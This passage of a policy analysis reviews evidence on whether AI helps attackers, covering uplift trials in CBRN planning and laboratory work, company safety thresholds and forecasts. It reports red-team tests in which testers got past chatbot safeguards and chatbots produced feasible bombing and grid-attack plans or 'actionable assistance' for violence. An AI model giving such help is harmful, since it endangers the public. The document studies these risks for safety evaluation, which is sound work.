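The timing gives some support to the distinction between AI that advises attackers and AI that acts for them. Chatbots that could explain hacking had been available for almost four years before the rise that the British centre reported, and that rise involved agents. But the models also became much more capable and much cheaper over those years, so agents may account for only part of the rise, and better advice may account for some of the rest.

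The targets also differ in what protects them. If ordinary security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks, many organisations had left themselves exposed and had been safe mostly because criminals lacked the time to attack them. Crowds are just as exposed, yet few people attack them, so a shortage of labour is evidently not what holds back most potential killers.

Far more people are willing to commit cybercrime than to attack a crowd, because cybercrime offers money, usually from a safe distance, and lets offenders avoid seeing whom they harm. Removing an obstacle to execution therefore quickly produces many more cybercrimes. The cybercrime figures give little reason to expect a similar surge in attacks on crowds by methods that anyone can already use.

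## What uplift studies have measured

Uplift studies give an AI model to some people, withhold it from similar people and compare the results. The comparison shows what difference the AI made, which we can't learn from accounts of attackers who used AI because we don't know how they would have managed without it. Since volunteers can't be allowed to carry out an attack, each study uses a stand-in for one part of the attack chain, so two studies may have tested quite different things.

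| Kind of study | Who does the task | What the researchers supply | Part of the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test | An AI model alone | The questions | Advice on execution |
| Planning trial | People with and without AI | A goal, and often the weapon and target | Mostly execution, on paper |
| Laboratory trial | People with and without AI | The goal, a laboratory and harmless materials | Hands-on execution |
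| Prompt test | Testers who pose as attackers | The requests | Whether a chatbot will answer, on ideation or execution |

Few of these designs measure ideation, and none measures whether AI makes people more willing to attack, because the participants don't want to hurt anyone.

### The early planning trials

One of the earliest exercises concerned ideas. Chan and colleagues recount that in 2023, non-scientists in a classroom at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology questioned chatbots, which within an hour had named candidate pandemic pathogens and suggested ways to acquire them. The exercise had no control group, and lists of dangerous diseases are easy to find with a search engine, so we can't tell whether the chatbots added anything.

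In 2024, OpenAI ran a controlled trial in which 50 experts and 50 students had either the internet alone or the internet and its GPT-4 model. OpenAI scored ideation separately from later stages, such as acquiring and producing a biological agent. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-4 improved accuracy mildly at most, and that the gain was not statistically significant.

This trial remains one of the few controlled tests of ideation. Because its participants were already working on biological threats, it could test whether GPT-4 improved their ideas about such threats, but not whether a chatbot would lead someone considering a rifle attack to consider a biological weapon.

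In a RAND study from the same year, Mouton, Lucas and Guest randomly assigned 15 teams to plan biological attacks using either the internet alone or the internet and an AI model. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64), according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* by Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), who ran a much larger trial themselves. If AI made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large almost two times in three.

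A trial with fifteen teams can reliably detect only a very large effect. By a rough calculation, even with the teams split evenly, it would have an 80 per cent chance of finding a difference only if the average team with AI outdid about 94 per cent of the teams without it. The models also dated from the summer of 2023. The result is therefore weak evidence that AI was no help then, and almost no evidence about current models.

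Anthropic's trials in 2025 found larger differences. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those without it, and participants with Claude Sonnet 4 about 1.7 times as high. But each group had only eight to ten people, so one or two unusually able participants could account for much of the difference. Even so, the Opus 4 result was part of the reason Anthropic adopted stricter safeguards.

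### Amazon's planning trial

Gupta and colleagues, mostly at Amazon, worked with specialists from Nemesys Insights, including Gary Ackerman, who helped introduce START's database of CBRN plots. The researchers invited more than 7,000 people and obtained usable plans from 527 "red teams". Each team was apparently one person, although the term normally means a group that plays the attacker. The group sizes in the paper add up to 531 rather than 527, but the difference is too small to affect the conclusions.

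Participants who planned chemical, biological or radiological attacks had taken at least one relevant college course but had no degree in the field. Gupta and colleagues left out complete beginners, who they thought could not act on a model's advice, and experts, who would not need it. Participants who planned nuclear attacks did not have to meet a minimum requirement.

Each participant received a one-page profile of a fictional attacker, covering his life history, his path into extremism and his motives. For the chemical, biological and radiological plans, the attacker was a man acting alone with $7,500, and the scenario specified the harmful agent, the place, the event and the aim of causing at least 100 casualties. For the nuclear plan, the attacker was a smuggler with $75,000 who wanted to obtain and transport material for a weapon. Participants had to work out the remaining steps, from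 getting the materials to avoiding the authorities.

The researchers divided the participants into three groups. One group planned for six hours with a search engine, then returned to revise its plans for four hours with an unreleased AI model. A second group had only the search engine and did not return, and a third had the model from the start. The researchers could therefore measure separately how much the model helped people create a plan and how much it helped them improve one.

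A panel of 67 experts scored the plans. At least two technical experts and two experts on terrorist or criminal operations assessed each plan, without knowing whether AI had helped write it. Between them, they rated the quality of each stage and estimated the chance that the whole attack would work. Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant and equal to at least a tenth of the rating scale, both when people created plans and when they revised them.

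The table gives the results. The estimated chances are averages for the plans made with AI. The technical experts' figure comes first, followed by the operational experts' figure.

| Weapon | Material uplift | AI instruction rated expert-level or better | Chance of delivery | Chance of mass casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11%, 23% | 11%, 19% |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7%, 25% | 3%, 20% |
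| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23%, 25% | 21%, 21% |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8%, 14% | Not in the scenario |

Only the radiological plans improved materially, especially in the technical content of plans that people created from scratch. In the chemical domain, the model came close to materially improving the operational side of existing plans but did not improve the science.

The rule for material uplift is strict, because an attacker needs only one kind of help, but a model that greatly improved new plans and did nothing for existing ones would not qualify. In at least one domain, the model significantly improved one kind of planning and worsened the other.

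Good instruction did not guarantee uplift either. The experts rated the chemical and radiological instruction almost equally, yet only the radiological planners benefited materially. Perhaps the chemical planners could find similar information with a search engine, or could not use the better advice. Testing how well a model explains something is therefore a poor substitute for measuring how much the explanation helps people.

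The experts' estimates of success look too high. START's database contains 387 chemical plots in which someone apparently meant to release an agent, and 11 of these (3 per cent) caused 100 casualties or more. None of the 89 comparable biological plots or 42 radiological plots did. Yet the operational experts gave the AI-assisted plans roughly a one in five chance of success in all three domains. For the biological plans, the technical experts' estimate was less than a seventh of the operational experts'. The more plausible explanation for the high estimates is that the plans looked more workable on paper than they were. The alternative is that AI made near-beginners much better plotters than the real ones within hours.

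The trial did not test ideation. Gupta and colleagues list the choice of weapon type, agent and target as the first three steps of an attack, but they supplied all three. The results therefore don't show whether the model would have led anyone to choose a radiological weapon. Few plotters have chosen one, so help with radiological plans might add little harm unless something also drew attackers to these weapons. A model that also suggested the weapon could add more harm than the trial measured, or reduce harm by drawing a novice away from a rifle.

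Nobody carried out any of the plans, which Gupta and colleagues call the most fundamental limitation of their study. The uplift also came from a version of the model that Amazon did not release. After the company changed the model's training and content filters, the model no longer exceeded the researchers' limits in repeat tests.

### How well ratings predict results

Planning trials depend on experts recognising a good plan without seeing anyone try it. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested this ability in a harmless field, research on software that processes language. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers one idea, either from a human expert or from a system that used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out their idea and wrote a short paper about it. Fifty-eight reviewers then scored the projects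 without knowing where the ideas came from. In an earlier study, similar reviewers had scored the same ideas before anyone carried them out.

| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Expected effectiveness, on paper | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| Effectiveness, once carried out | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| Overall, on paper | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| Overall, once carried out | 3.4 | 4.0 |

Reviewers scored the AI ideas clearly higher than the human ideas on paper, but that lead disappeared once the ideas were carried out. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores. The human ideas finished ahead, though the difference was not statistically significant when each idea was counted once. Si and colleagues therefore have good evidence that reviewers overrated the AI ideas, but not that the AI ideas were worse. Scores on paper also poorly predicted which individual ideas would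 do well.

If Gupta and colleagues' experts overrated AI-assisted plans as much as Si and colleagues' reviewers overrated AI ideas, the bias alone could produce an apparent uplift. The AI ideas lost about 1.8 points more on effectiveness than the human ideas, or a fifth of the scale, while Gupta and colleagues required an improvement of only a tenth. With such a bias, the radiological result would be less alarming than it looks, and the biological and nuclear results would be more reassuring, because AI did not materially improve those ratings even with the bias in its favour.

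The comparison has limits. Si and colleagues tested new research ideas, which often fail for reasons nobody can foresee, while an attacker can copy something that has worked. People wrote the attack plans in Amazon's trial, even if a model helped them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also an old model, and a newer one may be better at predicting what will work. But even if a model had good judgement, the experts would find it just as hard to grade a plan that nobody has tried.

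### Answering questions about laboratory work

Knowledge tests avoid some of this difficulty because their questions have known answers. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, covers practical problems in virus research, such as why an experiment has gone wrong. Each question lists several statements, and the test-taker must select all the true ones to be marked correct. According to Chan and colleagues, the best model in the original study scored 43.8 per cent, compared with 22.1 per cent for virologists answering questions in their own specialities.

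Evaluators use such tests because troubleshooting is a plausible obstacle for beginners. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting such tests, gives a sample justification. It assumes a small group with about $15,000 and at most an undergraduate science degree, for whom specialised laboratory technique is a major barrier. A model that gave this group PhD-level advice would then be worrying.

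The Virology Capabilities Test is a good test of whether a model knows how to troubleshoot virology lab work. But in each question, an expert has already noticed the problem, described it in the right terms and left out irrelevant details. A beginner with a ruined sample has to do all of that before asking for help, and may not realise that the sample is ruined.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments eight sets of tasks on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some participants could use only the internet, and others could also put questions to several AI models from 2025.

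Access to AI raised average accuracy from about 5 per cent to more than 17 per cent, making participants about three and a half times as likely to be right. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, beginners scored 5.1 per cent without AI and 27.7 per cent with it, while experts without AI scored 22.2 per cent. This is strong evidence that AI can give beginners access to specialist knowledge. The beginners still got almost three-quarters of the questions wrong, though, and the models usually scored higher alone than the beginners did with their help, perhaps because the beginners could not tell which answers to trust.

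AI helped with every set of tasks except a long exercise in virus design. Participants without AI scored 58 per cent and those with it scored 53 per cent, but the difference was not significant. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect that finding it would have been the hardest part. If so, part of the uplift on the other tasks may come from faster searching. AI would then help an attacker who already had the right documents less than one who did not know what to look for.

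Only ten people, none with a scientific background, did the multiple-choice and written tasks. Each worked both with and without AI, which controls well for differences in their ability, but ten people may not be typical of beginners in general. Some also had experience testing AI models, which would make them better users than most.

Using AI also made people's answers about 38 words longer on average and more likely to set out the reasoning in steps. This style doesn't affect scores in a test with known answers, but in a planning trial it could impress an expert who has to judge how complete a plan is. It could also let experts tell which plans had AI help, even if they hadn't been told.

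### Beginners in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in a real laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Most were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the usual safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet.

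The researchers asked all participants to use harmless materials to complete a series of tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They set the goals but provided no protocols, and trained participants only in safety and general AI use. Participants had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

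The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

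So few people finished that the trial had little chance of finding a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Specialists and experienced forecasters surveyed had also been too optimistic, predicting 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it.

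The results for individual tasks were more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

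After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95 per cent range is 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might slightly reduce the chance of success at a typical task, but it is unlikely to quadruple it.

A gain of this size could matter if it multiplied across tasks. If AI raised the chance of passing each of five such tasks by a factor of 1.42, the chance of passing all five would rise almost sixfold. The trial gives little support for this, because the gain estimated by the same model for all three core tasks together was 1.32, whereas multiplying three gains of 1.42 would give 2.9. But the range around 1.32 runs from 0.69 to 2.35, and most of those who succeeded at one task failed at another, so the trial was a poor test of how gains combine.

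The results also suggest that the models' advice was more useful for growing cells, where their instructions were clear, than for the DNA task, where they often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. The AI group requested materials sooner than the other group, but its requests were not correct more often. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because some techniques are easier to copy from a video than from text. During the trial, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people with AI became less convinced that it did.

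Some of these obstacles are likely to be smaller now. The DNA errors were failures of knowledge and analysis, and AI models have improved greatly at both since mid-2025. Better answers would help less when someone contaminates a sample and doesn't notice. The trial is therefore a useful measurement of one generation of models, but it should not be treated as an upper limit for later ones.

Five beginners in the control group completed all three core tasks with no AI and no teacher. Growing cells was easier to learn without a mentor than researchers had expected. At the control group's success rate, 66 of 1,000 willing beginners would succeed without AI. But they would first have to get into a suitable laboratory and obtain the materials without attracting attention, and Hong and colleagues had supplied both. They also gave participants DNA fragments and simplified parts of the work, so nobody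 showed they could complete a whole project alone.

A smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory points the same way but is weaker evidence. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five had only the internet, and the other five also had OpenAI's o1 model. Three people with AI finished on the first attempt, compared with one person without it. If AI made no difference, the AI group would still have a lead at least this large about one time in four by chance.

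After a second attempt, the reported totals were four with AI and three without, although the description of the second attempts implies that the total without AI should be two. Experts also helped people who got stuck, which would have reduced any difference between the groups. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that such studies should concentrate on how AI helps instead of on reaching statistical significance. In early trials, for instance, a version of ChatGPT that could use video told people to press a red button on machines that had none. Observations like this can identify what goes wrong, but a government still needs numbers to judge how much danger a model adds.

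The 4.16 from the computer tasks is a ratio of odds, while the 1.42 from the laboratory is a ratio of success rates, and Chan and colleagues warn against comparing such estimates directly. A more cautious conclusion is that AI from mid-2025 clearly helped beginners answer questions about biology, but helped them do laboratory work only modestly, if at all.

### What chatbots will answer

Prompt tests come closer to measuring ideation, because the tester can ask a chatbot to choose the target and method. In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, reports that two of the chatbots produced information for a bombing meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two for attacks on the electrical grid. The answers included targets, locations,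 timing and methods, and each plan took less than 12 hours to produce.

GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged them feasible. All four chatbots' safeguards responded at some point, for instance by refusing to answer or suspending an account, but the testers got around them. GAO acknowledges that the information was not new, but warns that a chatbot could assemble scattered information into a plan within hours instead of weeks or months.

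These tests only partly involved ideation. According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), GAO chose the two kinds of attack itself after talking to experts, then assigned the chatbots to them at random. The chatbots supplied more specific choices, such as where and when to attack. The testers already knew what kind of attack to ask about, so they had done some of the thinking that an attacker might fail to do.

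GAO's tests also did not measure uplift, because they examined what four chatbots would produce without comparing how well people did with and without a chatbot. Its investigators may have been more persistent and better informed than most attackers. The claim about saving weeks or months is plausible, but testing it would require similar people to make similar plans with a search engine. Even if the claim is true, faster planning would help only attackers who are held back by planning time.

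Another test covered more chatbots and used direct questions about violence against people. In late 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN posed as users planning attacks in 18 scenarios, including school shootings, assassinations and bombings. Across ten chatbots, about 75 per cent of responses contained "actionable assistance", according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Perplexity helped in every case and Meta AI in 97 per cent.

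Some of this help may have added nothing. ChatGPT, for example, provided campus maps, which universities generally publish for visitors. Such a map counts the same in a refusal rate as advice that an attacker could not have found elsewhere. A chatbot could therefore fail the test often and still provide little uplift, or refuse 99 requests and provide a lot by answering the one on which an attacker was stuck.

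The same limitation applies to Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark. Such benchmarks are useful for comparing safeguards because they are easy to repeat and the differences between chatbots can be large. In the test by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Claude discouraged violence in 76 per cent of cases, while the average across chatbots was 12 per cent. Discouragement could affect intent, which none of the trials measured, but the testers had no intention of attacking anyone, so the test could not show whether discouragement would change an attacker's mind.

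Choosing a target is also a doubtful test of what attackers lack, since unprotected crowds are easy to find without AI. Uplift in ideation would mean that people who start without a method make more dangerous choices, given their own abilities, with a chatbot than without one. In GAO's test, chatbots produced a feasible plan on request, but the test could not show whether the plan was better than one the tester would have made alone.

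## Which AI capabilities to test first

The companies that build the most capable AI models have already decided which abilities to test, based on assumptions about what holds attackers back. Each publishes a safety framework with thresholds, the levels of ability at which it will take extra precautions.

### What the frameworks cover

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) each set separate thresholds for help with known weapons and help with new ones. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Amazon's framework focus on people with limited means or knowledge.

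| Company | Threshold | Who would gain | Step assumed to be binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats | Novices with a basic technical background | Making a known weapon |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or complete the whole production cycle without people | Experts, or anyone with the equipment | Designing a new weapon, or the laboratory work itself |
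| Anthropic, known weapons | "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Making or obtaining a weapon and using it |
| Anthropic, new weapons | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" | A well-funded team without a world-leading specialist | Expertise in designing a new weapon |
| Google | "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios", with severe expected harm | People or groups with modest resources | Any part of developing, preparing or carrying out an attack |
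| Amazon | "enable a non-subject matter expert to reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon" | Non-experts | Making and using a weapon |

All these thresholds assume that someone already wants to attack. The ones for novices mostly also assume that the attacker has chosen a weapon, and they treat execution as the hard part. The thresholds for new weapons include some ideation, since designing a weapon means inventing a method, but they do not cover whether a would-be attacker thinks of using a biological weapon at all. Anthropic states its assumption most explicitly, calling scarce expertise the primary barrier to new weapons and suggesting that only a few hundred people may have it.

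All members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, consider it important to measure how much AI helps low-skilled people, but only some have a threshold for experts, according to the Forum's brief *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025). The brief also acknowledges that "significant" help has no agreed meaning. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes OpenAI's High threshold as unclear. Righetti offers a more exact threshold for laboratory work, which would be met if a trial showed that AI enabled an additional 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza.

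The companies also use different baselines. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, Google with a world without generative AI, and Amazon with other publicly available research and tools. If those tools include rival AI models, Amazon could measure less uplift over time even as all the models became more dangerous. A fixed baseline year avoids this problem, though the Frontier Model Forum warns that it may be too inflexible in the long run.

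The word "reliably" could also make Amazon's threshold too high. If 100 novices tried and AI gave each a one in 20 chance, about five would succeed, even though none could rely on succeeding.

Some companies already treat the novice threshold as crossed. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that OpenAI classified its ChatGPT Agent as High in biology as a precaution. Anthropic already has protections to stop its models from helping with known weapons, and it plans to maintain or improve them. Another knowledge test showing that a model understands biology would therefore change little at either company.

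### Comparing the capabilities

A test is most useful if the capability could greatly increase harm and the result could still change a decision. Troubleshooting is a strong candidate for biological weapons, where skill has clearly mattered, but tests should measure how long people take as well as whether they finish. Righetti used a survey in which the median respondent gave a science or engineering graduate a 0.8 per cent chance of making an influenza virus after three months' effort, 3.5 per cent after six and 7 per cent after twelve. He concludes that AI would probably have to speed up novices substantially within three to six months to have a large effect, because few would persist for longer. On those figures, a model that let a novice make six months' progress in three would more than quadruple his chance of success at three months, even if he could eventually have learned the same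 things without it.

Help with planning and staying undetected belongs in the same test as help with laboratory work, since other people stopped most known American plots. Kempkey and colleagues point out that an AI adviser can be as flexible as a human one while letting an attacker work alone. Separate trials of planning and laboratory work can't show how many people could do both. Reviewers of Righetti's work warned that people who succeed in the laboratory may also be unusually good at the other parts of an attack.

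The companies' thresholds don't cover advice on choosing among known methods, although lone attackers often choose badly. Testing a model's ability to give this advice would be cheap because it needs no laboratory. The test would have to account for the attacker's abilities, since an ambitious suggestion can make an unskilled person less dangerous.

Inventing new methods matters little for ordinary attacks but could matter greatly for the worst ones. Righetti estimates that AI coaching in both laboratory work and planning would raise expected deaths in epidemics started by lone attackers from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Help with identifying a virus likely to cause an epidemic would raise them to 50,000 (range 3,000 to 984,000). If Montague is right that a new organism's spread is hard to predict, even a very capable model would have trouble providing that help.

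Only Google has a threshold that comes close to covering AI's effect on an attacker's resolve. Its exploratory level for harmful manipulation covers models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings. This fits mass persuasion better than a chatbot that keeps one would-be attacker from giving up. Researchers could test such encouragement harmlessly by measuring whether an AI companion keeps volunteers working at a long, dull and lawful task that others abandon.

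Agents that buy materials or run laboratory equipment could reduce the skill and patience an attacker needs, and perhaps remove the need for accomplices. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes access to laboratories and sensitive materials as a remaining barrier, though not an absolute one. OpenAI's Critical threshold covers a model that does all the work, but an agent could be dangerous well before that, for instance if it handled the purchases and the hardest half of the laboratory steps. The rise in cybercrime involving agents is a reason to test these capabilities early, using harmless materials and consenting suppliers.

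For catastrophic attacks, the most valuable next test would combine these kinds of help. Over several months, novices with an AI adviser and an AI agent would plan, obtain harmless materials and do the laboratory work themselves. This would be slow and expensive. Tests of whether AI helps people choose methods, and whether it encourages them, cost much less and could run at the same time, while specialists continue to test models for help with new weapons.

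### Different attackers, different gaps

The table gives the most likely constraint for each type of attacker. The novice has two rows because a knife attack and a biological attack are difficult for different reasons.

| Attacker | Likely constraint | AI capability that would relax it | Tested now? | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone novice with a simple weapon | Will, then poor choice of method | Encouragement, and advice that suits the attacker's abilities | Barely, mostly by asking chatbots for harmful answers | No trial measures persistence or the choice of method |
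| Lone novice with a chemical or biological weapon | Skill, persistence and access to materials | Months of troubleshooting and planning help, or agents that do the work | Yes, more than anything else | Trials separate planning from laboratory work, and researchers supply the materials |
| Organised group | Particular technical problems, poor management and, in peaceful countries, detection | Troubleshooting, translation and coordination | Partly | Most trial participants work alone, and the main frameworks do not cover conventional weapons |
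| Trained scientist | Will, colleagues who might notice and, for new weapons, missing knowledge | Scientific design, and agents that replace colleagues | Partly, under the thresholds for new weapons | No trial measures whether AI lets a scientist do a team's work unnoticed |

Evaluators concentrate on novices, even if scientists are more dangerous now, because AI could increase the risk from novices by a larger factor. Righetti's estimates illustrate this, although their inputs are little more than informed guesses. He assumes that AI coaching would double the share of laboratory biologists with doctorates who could make a virus, from 20 to 40 per cent, but raise the share among science and engineering graduates from 1 to 11 per cent. He also assumes that the biologists are currently ten times as likely to try. On his central figures, the biologists account for roughly 70 per cent of the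 risk today, but would account for less than a fifth if everyone had AI coaching.

Tests on individuals are a poor guide to what an organised group could do, because a group can divide the work and check a model's answers against its members' experience. Trials with small teams would show whether AI mainly fills gaps in a team's knowledge or helps its members work together, and the two effects call for different safeguards.

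### Likely attacks or severe ones

Nearly all the effort described so far concerns unconventional weapons. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) lists CBRN weapons, advanced cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour, but not guns or ordinary explosives, as the areas that companies increasingly agree their frameworks should cover.

Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, argues in *Overlooking the obvious* (Breaking Defense, September 2026) that AI companies have prepared for the most dangerous attacks and neglected the most probable ones. Terrorists already kill thousands of people a year with guns and explosives, and the best-documented uses of AI by armed groups involve conventional weapons.

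Brobst compares pairs of attacks to show what better information could do. The 1995 Oklahoma City bombing killed 168 people, far more than the Boston Marathon bombing. The 2015 Paris attacks killed 130, while the San Bernardino shooting that year killed 14. He attributes the differences largely to knowledge, planning and logistics, all of which AI can help with.

The comparisons only partly support him. The Oklahoma City bombers learned from military training, printed manuals and a novel. The Boston bombers had the internet but built much smaller bombs, so more information evidently did not make the later attackers deadlier. The Paris attackers had more people than the couple in San Bernardino, and an organisation behind them. AI can help with a plan, but it can't supply military experience or a team of willing gunmen.

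The usual reply to Brobst is that a biological attack could be so much worse that it deserves priority even if it is unlikely. In its framework, OpenAI reserves its closest tracking for risks of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The danger must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused the same harm at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021. Most conventional attacks meet neither condition. OpenAI adds that its other safety measures cover many less severe harms, so it is not necessarily ignoring a conventional attack that falls outside the framework.

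Rough numbers favour the reply, but perhaps by less than its supporters expect. Terrorism killed 5,582 people worldwide in 2025, so if AI doubled that toll, it would add 5,582 deaths a year. Righetti estimates that giving lone attackers an AI coach would add 12,000 expected deaths a year from epidemics alone. Median figures from the specialists and forecasters who reviewed his work imply about 6,000, close to the increase from doubling all terrorism deaths. Their estimates of the total with AI ranged from 550 to 250,000 deaths a year, so the case for testing biological weapons capabilities first depends heavily on how much weight the upper end gets.

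A better argument for first testing how much AI helps with biological attacks is that waiting to learn from real ones is too dangerous. Conventional attacks are frequent enough for companies and the police to see how attackers use AI and adjust the safeguards, but a single engineered epidemic could kill millions before anyone had learned much. Testing is therefore the only acceptable way to learn about the biological risk, while for conventional weapons it adds to what people already learn from incidents.

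This justifies an order of priority, but not leaving out conventional weapons. Brobst wants companies to treat them as about as important as CBRN weapons, hire specialists in them and include probability in risk reviews. He also wants companies to work with the authorities to identify accounts used for illicit purposes, even when individual conversations break no rules, and to strengthen safeguards on translating weapons manuals and designing replacement parts. Boko Haram's use of chatbots to understand captured equipment supports strengthening these safeguards, although stricter rules would hinder the many people who use AI for lawful translation and repair. A modest first step would be a trial in which small untrained teams repair unfamiliar but harmless machinery, with and without AI.

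### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey that combined severity and probability. The institute asked 46 specialists in biology or biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records for the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. It then asked how their answers would change in each of 13 scenarios in which AI had reached a particular level of ability.

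| Scenario | Median expert's annual risk |
|---|---|
| No assumption about AI | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with stronger safeguards on AI and checks on orders of synthetic genetic material | 0.4% |

The experts' fivefold increase in estimated risk, to 1.5 per cent, if AI does well on the Virology Capabilities Test is weaker support for testing troubleshooting first than it seems. The test has no laboratory component, and most of the experts did not expect AI to match the best team until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The experts may have underestimated the danger, or they may have assumed that a model able to pass the test would also be far more capable than o3 in other ways. If they assumed the latter,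 1.5 per cent is too high for a model that only passes the test.

In the influenza scenario, half of all non-experts could make the virus. Righetti puts the present share at about 1 per cent even among science and engineering graduates, so the number of capable people would grow enormously. Yet the experts' median estimate of the risk rose only about fourfold. They must have expected something other than skill to limit the risk, such as a shortage of willing people, the difficulty of obtaining materials or the chance that an epidemic would not spread.

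The survey summary does not separate these reasons. The scenarios vary what AI can do, but the summary gives no estimate of how many people would want to attack, so each forecaster's answer depends on an unstated assumption about that number. Some may have assumed that it stays the same, and others that it would rise if the task became easier. The survey did ask how long people would persist, and Righetti reports only minor differences between the answers for experts and non-experts.

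The forecasters later saw the results of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which AI did not significantly improve novices' overall success. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, most then slightly lowered their forecasts of a large outbreak in 2028, and their answers moved closer together. They also predicted that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of an outbreak would be twice as high. They evidently think that laboratory skill is one of several obstacles and that laboratory trials provide evidence about it.

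### Testing ideation without a list of attacks

Evaluators could test ideation by asking a model to propose attacks and having experts grade them, but a successful test would produce a ranked list that nobody should have. Even a ranking of methods already in the news would be an attention hazard, because it would show attackers which ones experts rate highest.

A safer test would use only broad categories of attack from the historical record. Each participant would receive a profile of a fictional attacker's skills, money, time and aims, then choose from a fixed list of well-known methods. Half the participants would have an AI model. Researchers would score each choice by how often similar attackers had succeeded with that method and how much harm they had done. Nobody would write a plan or ask the model for a new method, and researchers would publish only the difference between the two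 groups' average scores.

Gupta and colleagues wrote profiles of this kind for Amazon's trial, but they also assigned the weapon and target. A new trial could let volunteers choose both, and end before any planning began. The score would still be rough, because some methods have rarely been tried and some have failed only because the people who tried them were incompetent. Volunteers may also choose more calmly than real attackers do. The test would at least measure the kind of ideation in which attackers have most often fallen short.

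Testing invention takes a different approach, because no historical list contains the answer. The Frontier Model Forum suggests testing whether a model can generate or assess ideas for biological threats, and gives predicting the results of unpublished experiments as an example of the scientific reasoning involved. The experiments could be harmless. Graders in Si and colleagues' study had to guess which ideas would work, but here researchers would know the correct answers, and the model could not have read them. A low score would be reassuring, though a high one would not prove that the model could design a weapon.

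For some questions, evaluators will still need realistic examples. The Forum recommends that biosafety experts red-team models to test ideas. These experts could work on isolated computers, let each grader see only a few answers, destroy the text afterwards and report only whether the model passed a threshold set in advance. There are precedents for holding details back. Righetti left some operational strategies out of his report because they were sensitive, and OpenAI expects to consult the US government about nuclear and radiological risks partly because some of the information is classified.

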